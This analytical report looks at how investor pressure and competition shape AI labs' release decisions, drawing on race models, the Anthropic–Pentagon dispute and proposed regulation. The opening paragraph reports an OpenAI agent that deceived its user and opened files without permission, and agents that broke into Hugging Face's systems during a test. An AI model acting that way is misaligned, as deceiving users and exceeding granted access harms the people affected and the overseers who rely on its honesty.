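Shelving the model also made commercial sense in some ways. An agent that deceives its user and opens files without permission is a poor product, particularly for a company that now earns more from businesses than from consumers. OpenAI also had reason to be careful because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. A similar incident with a public product could have been much more damaging.

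In late October OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking and cut its fundraising target to $20 billion. Press reports attributed both cuts to falling AI shares, OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's listing, and none mentioned GPT-6.1 or its cancellation. OpenAI collected the first $11 billion in early November, before it released GPT-6.2. No published account shows that investors asked it to release or withhold the model.

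### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts for national security work prohibited customers from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws this timeline from a court opinion:

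- On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept the new terms.
- On 26 February, Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk".
- On 6 March, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

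The contract that Anthropic lost was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could have lost much more, because companies that supply the Pentagon might also have to stop using Claude. In court filings in March, Anthropic's executives estimated that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. They said more than 100 business customers had expressed concern. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports advice from Blank Rome lawyers that contractors should assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

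The refusal also won Anthropic some customers. Within days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. Anthropic's total revenue kept growing quickly, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. In August a federal district court in California largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude presented a security risk.

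On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

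Some investors wanted Anthropic to calm the dispute. Reuters reported in March that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that the venture firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ had also been in contact with Anthropic's executives. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration, and some privately complained about Amodei's diplomacy. Investors could want the dispute calmed without wanting Anthropic to permit autonomous weapons, and Reuters did not establish how many wanted the company to give up its restrictions.

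Microsoft publicly sided with Anthropic and asked the California court to temporarily block the designation, although Microsoft is itself a large supplier to the Pentagon. It had invested in Anthropic and sold Claude to its own customers, so it had a financial interest in Anthropic winning.

Anthropic kept its restrictions despite the private pressure, and investors invested another $65 billion less than three months after the designation. This suggests that a lab with fast-growing sales can refuse a powerful customer and still raise money. A lab that depended on the government for a third of its revenue might have decided differently.

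### Why an investor might want caution

Investors lose money if a release leads to lawsuits, fines or bans. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI was still looking for investors, who had to consider what the case might cost. SpaceX's shareholders also bear the cost of its reserve for legal disputes, some of which are about Grok.

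Companies can normally insure against part of this risk. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance for smaller losses is limited too. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to pay legal claims. That year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover, to settle a copyright case brought by authors.

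Business customers can punish a lab's carelessness faster than a court can. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files wants to know the agent will follow instructions. Safety work that makes a model more reliable can therefore increase sales, but work on dangers no customer has experienced has less commercial value.

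A lab can also lose sales by enforcing its rules. Ina Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months came from customers who broke its policies or terms. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some experts believe much of it came from companies querying Claude on a huge scale to train their own models. Blocking them would mean losing that revenue, but it would also make Claude harder for competitors to copy.

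Shareholders' interest in caution is limited because they can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion can release a model now or spend another six months on safety, which would cost it $2 billion in profit. Releasing it now carries a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage and bankrupts the lab.

| | Loss if the accident happens | Average loss at a one in 1,000 chance | Is a $2 billion delay worthwhile? |
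|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | No |
| Society as a whole | $10 trillion | $10 billion | Yes |

A large pension fund or index fund might still prefer the delay, because it owns shares in thousands of other companies, which the same accident would hurt. Such funds own part of both Alphabet and Anthropic, but the founders of those companies can outvote them.

### What Anthropic told buyers about catastrophe

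Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The company said models might act independently and cause large-scale harm, and admitted that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline". It also said its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

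Anthropic's prospectus has about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length is weak evidence of concern for safety. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words, and fear of lawsuits encourages companies to list every risk. Anthropic's total also includes ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff.

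Several critics think Anthropic still said too little. Mowshowitz writes that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had been more direct before the company published the prospectus. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as The State of AI recounts.

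Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic warned that people might use its public statements about AI risk against it in court. His main criticism is that a prospectus covers harm only if it might cost shareholders money. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about harm to everyone else, such as workers who lose their skills by relying too much on AI.

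Anthropic promised investors only that its directors would balance its mission and profit, not that the mission would always come first. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that experts think this gives the company wide discretion to decide whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

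The duty could still matter in a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, their duty to shareholders would have required them to accept such a high offer. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse.

### Why the share price cannot settle the question

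Anthropic sold every share on offer, and the price rose 17% on the first day. Because a share price combines investors' opinions about everything a company does, the rise doesn't establish that they had read the warnings and approved of Anthropic's approach, though its supporters could argue this. To measure what investors think of safety spending, one would need the share price of an otherwise identical company that spent less on it.

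The investors Fried quotes were mainly interested in other things. Tomasz Tunguz of Theory Ventures cited Anthropic's rapid growth, high margin and operating profit as reasons for a high valuation, and the size of its computing commitments and the lack of guaranteed customer loyalty as reasons against one. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic played down what it would sacrifice for safety, some people may have bought the shares because they expected it to sacrifice very little.

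PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, considered Anthropic's governance in June. It gave the company a score of 8.0 and expected this to end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus disclosed more about founder control and the trust. It therefore saw much more room for the score to fall than to rise, but it was assessing the risk to investors rather than the quality of Anthropic's safety work.

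Anthropic's first-day rise of 17% is not informative either. Banks often price new shares low enough to attract buyers, and US listings since 1980 have risen by almost 19% on average on their first day. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that US share indexes fell to seven-month lows at the time, so a strong market did not cause the rise.

Share prices are especially bad at measuring the danger of extinction. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If that happens, bonds and gold will be worthless to the investor too, so the investor choosing between bonds and Anthropic's shares need only compare what they will be worth in the other 90% of cases. An investor can therefore believe Anthropic's worst warning and still pay full price for its shares.

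### How markets react to AI failures and delays

Economists use event studies to estimate how news affects a share price. They compare the price change around the news with the change they would have expected from the movement of the rest of the market. A 2004 study by Huseyin Cavusoglu and colleagues found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing an internet security breach.

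Economists have much less share-price data for AI labs, because OpenAI is still private and SpaceX and Anthropic listed only this year. Alphabet and Apple provide a few examples. The table below shows each company's share-price change minus the change in the Nasdaq Composite index, a cruder method than a full event study.

| Event | Trading day | Company's shares | Nasdaq index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
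| Bard gives a false answer in an advertisement | 8 February 2023 | Alphabet, down 7.7% | Down 1.7% | 6.0 points |
| Criticism of historically inaccurate images made by Gemini | 26 February 2024 | Alphabet, down 4.4% | Down 0.1% | 4.3 points |
| First full trading day after Apple delays a more personal Siri | 10 March 2025 | Apple, down 4.9% | Down 4.0% | 0.9 points |

Relative to the index, Alphabet's shares fell much more after two visible failures than Apple's did after a delay. Apple's shares had risen on the day it announced the delay. If investors generally reacted this way, a listed company would have a financial reason to fix a product before releasing it. But three days are far too few to establish this pattern, and Apple earns most of its money from devices that people would buy anyway. Investors may also have sold Alphabet's shares because they thought it was falling behind in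 AI, which would encourage it to hurry.

### Shareholder votes on AI risk

Shareholders can express a view about AI more directly by voting on a resolution. These votes are usually advisory, so a board may ignore even a majority. The boards opposed all the proposals in this table.

| Company and date | Subject of the requested report | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Misinformation created with AI | About 21% |
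| Apple, February 2024 | Use of AI and ethical guidelines for it | About 37% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Misinformation created with AI | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Misinformation created with AI | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Sources of the data used to train AI | About 36% |

The low figure at Alphabet understates support among ordinary investors, because Page and Brin held about 51% of the votes. If both followed the board's advice, more than a third of the remaining votes supported the proposal. Meta's result has a similar explanation, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes.

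All five proposals asked for information rather than for product delays or more spending on testing, which could have reduced profits. The votes therefore do not show how many shareholders would accept a lower return in exchange for safety.

Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a public company. US rules have generally required an investor to hold at least $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, before proposing a shareholder resolution. Under those rules, someone who bought shares at the listing could not propose a resolution until November 2027.

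## Why would a lab that fears harm still release early, and what would change that?

Labs sometimes hold a product back, but many of their own staff doubt that any lab can slow down much alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of this pressure that help explain why a lab would release something it considers risky, and which remedies might change its decision.

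### A race that punishes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The probability that the winning team's AI works equals that team's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

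A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works instead, and 0 after a disaster. Here e, for "enmity", measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams all have the same safety level s, and nobody knows how capable any team is. One team then cuts its safety level by a small amount d.

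- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by d/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team, so the benefit is d × s × e/μ.
- The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it is now more likely, by d, to cause a disaster. The cost is d/n.

Teams stop cutting safety at s = μ/(en), where a further cut would lose them as much as it gains. If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), the paper's formula.

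With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety settles at 0.5. If both teams were at 0.8, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.008 and lose only 0.005, so it would cut. At 0.5, the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so neither team has a reason to cut further. With four teams, each wins only a quarter of the time and so bears less of the risk it creates. A team then loses only 0.0025 from the same cut, and safety settles at 0.25.

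| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 75% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 (losing hurts less) | 0% | 50% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 1 (skipping precautions helps more) | 75% | 87.5% |

No team wants this result. If both teams in the first row chose total safety, each would win half the time without any disaster, raising its average payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. But each would then gain by cutting its own safety slightly, however much it feared a disaster.

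### Where investors enter

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss investors, but investors can change all three numbers in the formula. They raise e if a lab that comes second has trouble getting its next round of funding. In the two-team example, increasing e from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Investors also raise n when they fund another lab.

Deadlines are harder to represent because the model doesn't include time. But a tight deadline resembles a lower μ, because a lab that must launch within two months has little time to improve its technology, and skipping tests is one of the few ways left to get ahead.

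Investors can also make the race safer. A fund with shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic loses less when one beats the other, which lowers e, and a lab with plenty of cash can survive coming second. Under the formula, labs would race even without investors if their founders badly wanted to win.

### How consumer AI differs from the model

Consumer AI has no single winner. ChatGPT and Gemini each have more than a billion users, so coming second is not ruinous. Most failures also hurt one company rather than the whole industry. When Grok produced sexual images of real people, rival labs could keep selling their chatbots and learn from xAI's mistake. Both facts make it less urgent to be first. But a lab may care much less about harm to its users than about a disaster that would destroy its own business.

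Labs also release products repeatedly, so they can respond to one another and earn a reputation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify conditions that help developers to cooperate on safety:

- high trust that the others will cooperate;
- shared upside, meaning that everyone gains a lot if all are careful;
- shared downside, meaning that everyone loses a lot if nobody is;
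- low exposure, meaning that a lab loses little by being careful alone;
- low advantage, meaning that a lab gains little by being careless alone.

Investor pressure mainly affects exposure (what a careful lab loses when a rival is less careful) and advantage (what the rival gains). A careful lab that loses users just before a funding round may have to accept a lower valuation, while its less careful rival may get a higher one. Askell and colleagues also think that people exaggerate how much developers' interests conflict, and that correcting this would make cooperation easier.

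*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-maximising firms would hold back without government intervention. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If either firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high, while at intermediate levels either outcome is possible.

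Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year in a race but by 5% at the safe pace. The model's equations then imply that two evenly matched firms starting at the safety limit gain from slowing down only if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to at least 5% a year. A chatbot that flatters its users poses no such threat to the industry, so the model gives little reason to expect labs to slow down to prevent everyday consumer harms.

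Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are more likely to race if they value future profits less. This is another way investors can affect release decisions, because a shareholder who wants a quick return has less reason to protect profits ten years away.

The two models give opposite results on openness between rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, while Armstrong's teams choose once. Labs that release several AI systems a year are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

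Researchers have also tested a repeated race on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the game will end. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play the same game, unsafe development gives a higher payoff in every round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the player loses everything at the end.

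In the first paper's experimental game, players took more risks when they fell behind. This fits Google's haste after ChatGPT appeared and OpenAI's alarm when Gemini caught up. But the game leaves out boards, lawyers and safety staff, so it is better evidence of the temptation to take risks than of what a company would do.

### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Anthropic's founders feared that AI could be dangerous, but they started another company to build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends this as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful lab can publish safety methods for others to copy and put pressure on rivals through its good practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in that practice afterward.

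He thinks this works best for a lab in the lead, because it has more influence over the others, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The race model gives his argument some support. If one of the two teams in the example made a binding commitment to total safety, and its rival knew this, the rival's best response would be to raise its own safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. The rival would then win two times in three, so it would bear most of the risk it created and have less reason to add to it. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 12%.

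The careful team would benefit too, because its chance of winning without a disaster would rise from 25% to 33%. But the team could do even better by secretly breaking its promise, so the promise works only if it is hard to break. Anthropic's promise to pause was not hard to break, since the company withdrew it in February 2026.

The model also supports Anthropic's critics, because adding a fourth team that behaves like the other three raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. To avoid adding to the risk, Anthropic therefore has to improve its rivals' behaviour enough to make up for the extra competition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic's, but all three companies later weakened their commitments to hold back.

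Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over its race with OpenAI and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

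Anthropic also has a financial interest in this debate. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that can improve itself. So Anthropic's shareholders are paying for the same strategy that Amodei defends on grounds of safety.

### Which remedies change the payoff?

A remedy can make early release less profitable, or it can require a lab to tell outsiders what it is doing, which leaves the incentive to release early mostly unchanged.

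| Remedy | Status | Effect on the payoff from releasing early |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Request to the US government, July 2026 | None directly |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Small; mainly disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Small; mainly disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Small; disclosure that auditors check |
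| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitments, September 2026 | Small; audits without penalties |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal for a federal law, November 2026 | Large, if officials use the power to block releases |
| Profit caps | OpenAI removed its caps in 2025 | Lower rewards for investors, but only after great success |

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown, and their letter is not binding. But it may increase trust between labs, because staff at each company can see that many people at the others share their worry.

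### What disclosure laws can do

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law requires those reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI takes in that much about every 13 minutes, so it would not delay a launch just to avoid the fine.

Disclosure can still affect the payoff from early release indirectly. A lab that has to report an incident in the middle of a funding round may lose investors, and people harmed by its product can use the report in court. But a lab can rewrite the framework it publishes.

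Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. An auditor can discover that a lab skipped a test it had promised to run. But labs release models every few months, so the audit will often come after the launch.

Companies seem to think audits could harm them. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require.

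### Why the White House accord leaves the race alone

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They promised several layers of safety controls and audits, and the government has since given them until 31 December to hire outside auditors. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the labs develop AI.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which three labs race from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing each lab spends on research would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the chance to 4%. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, without limiting speed, would lower the chance only to 54%.

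These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He leaves sales to customers out of the labs' final payoff, so his result concerns the speed of research more than the release of chatbots. The comparison still shows why audits and speed limits are different remedies. An audit can make each step safer, but it does not reduce what a lab gains by taking the next step first.

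Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

According to Parekh's summary, Amodei wants a law with five parts. Companies near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Government or licensed testers could block training and releases. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels without matching gains in safety.

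The power to block releases would change the payoff most directly. If a law required a safety level of at least 0.8 in the two-team example, both teams would choose exactly 0.8. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 20%, and neither team would lose its place in the race.

The waiting period would do less to delay consumer products, because it limits what a lab does with a new model in its own research. The lab could still sell the model to the public in the meantime, and might even sell more, because research would use less of its computing power.

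A newer Californian bill, SB 27, has the same feature. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of its sponsors, explain the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. Developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research could use only a limited share of their computing power for that research. They would also have to wait before using a new model to automate research, but could offer it to customers immediately. The bill would therefore reduce the reward for racing ahead in research but leave labs free to rush out a chatbot.

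Anthropic has begun to follow parts of Amodei's plan voluntarily. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and according to Parekh it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. But it will wait only 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors, while Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap partly to investor pressure, but cites no investor who asked for a shorter wait. Competition is enough to explain the gap. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, so the delay evidently did not alarm the market, though the rise may have had other causes.

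David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small models cannot. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an audit costs $5 million, it would take half the revenue of a company with annual sales of $10 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate.

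Whether small companies would have to pay depends on how the law defines the companies it covers. Amodei's plan covers only those at or near the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October, Sacks said some ideas in an earlier bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, could be reasonable if limited to such companies. He objected to the bill's fixed threshold for training compute, which he said many startups would eventually cross. New York's threshold of $500 million in revenue avoids most of that problem.

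*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a different doubt about Amodei's motives. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to list its shares. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that keep it there. But Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any weakening of AI companies' liability for harm. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, so self-interest does not explain the whole plan.

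For ordinary consumer products, liability may matter more than a waiting period, because a lab that must compensate people harmed by its chatbot has a reason to test it longer. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, which could cost far more than any lab could pay.

A US law would also leave out Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the United States cannot pause because China will not. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Two 90-day waits would add up to about six months, although labs could keep using older models for research meanwhile. By early December, Congress had not passed any part of his plan.

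### Would profit caps help?

A profit cap limits the commercial reward for winning the race. In Gan's main example, removing the commercial contest before changing anything else closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between labs that race and labs that follow a common rule. But Gan set the strength of the contest to make his model reproduce a fast race, so this result does not prove that commercial rewards drive real labs to the same extent.

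Suppose a $10 million stake in a lab would be worth $3 billion if the lab came first and $400 million if it came second. Without a cap, the investor gains an extra $2.6 billion if the lab wins. OpenAI's original cap would have limited the stake to $1 billion, reducing that extra gain to $600 million. In the race model, the cap lowers e, the share of the winner's payoff lost by coming second, from 0.87 to 0.6. For two labs with μ = 1 that both followed their investors' interests, this would cut the chance of disaster from 42% to 17%.

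Even with a cap, founders may want to win for reasons other than money. The cap would also have to apply to every competing lab, because OpenAI's experience suggests that a lab that adopted one alone would struggle to raise money. None of the laws or proposals described here includes such a cap.
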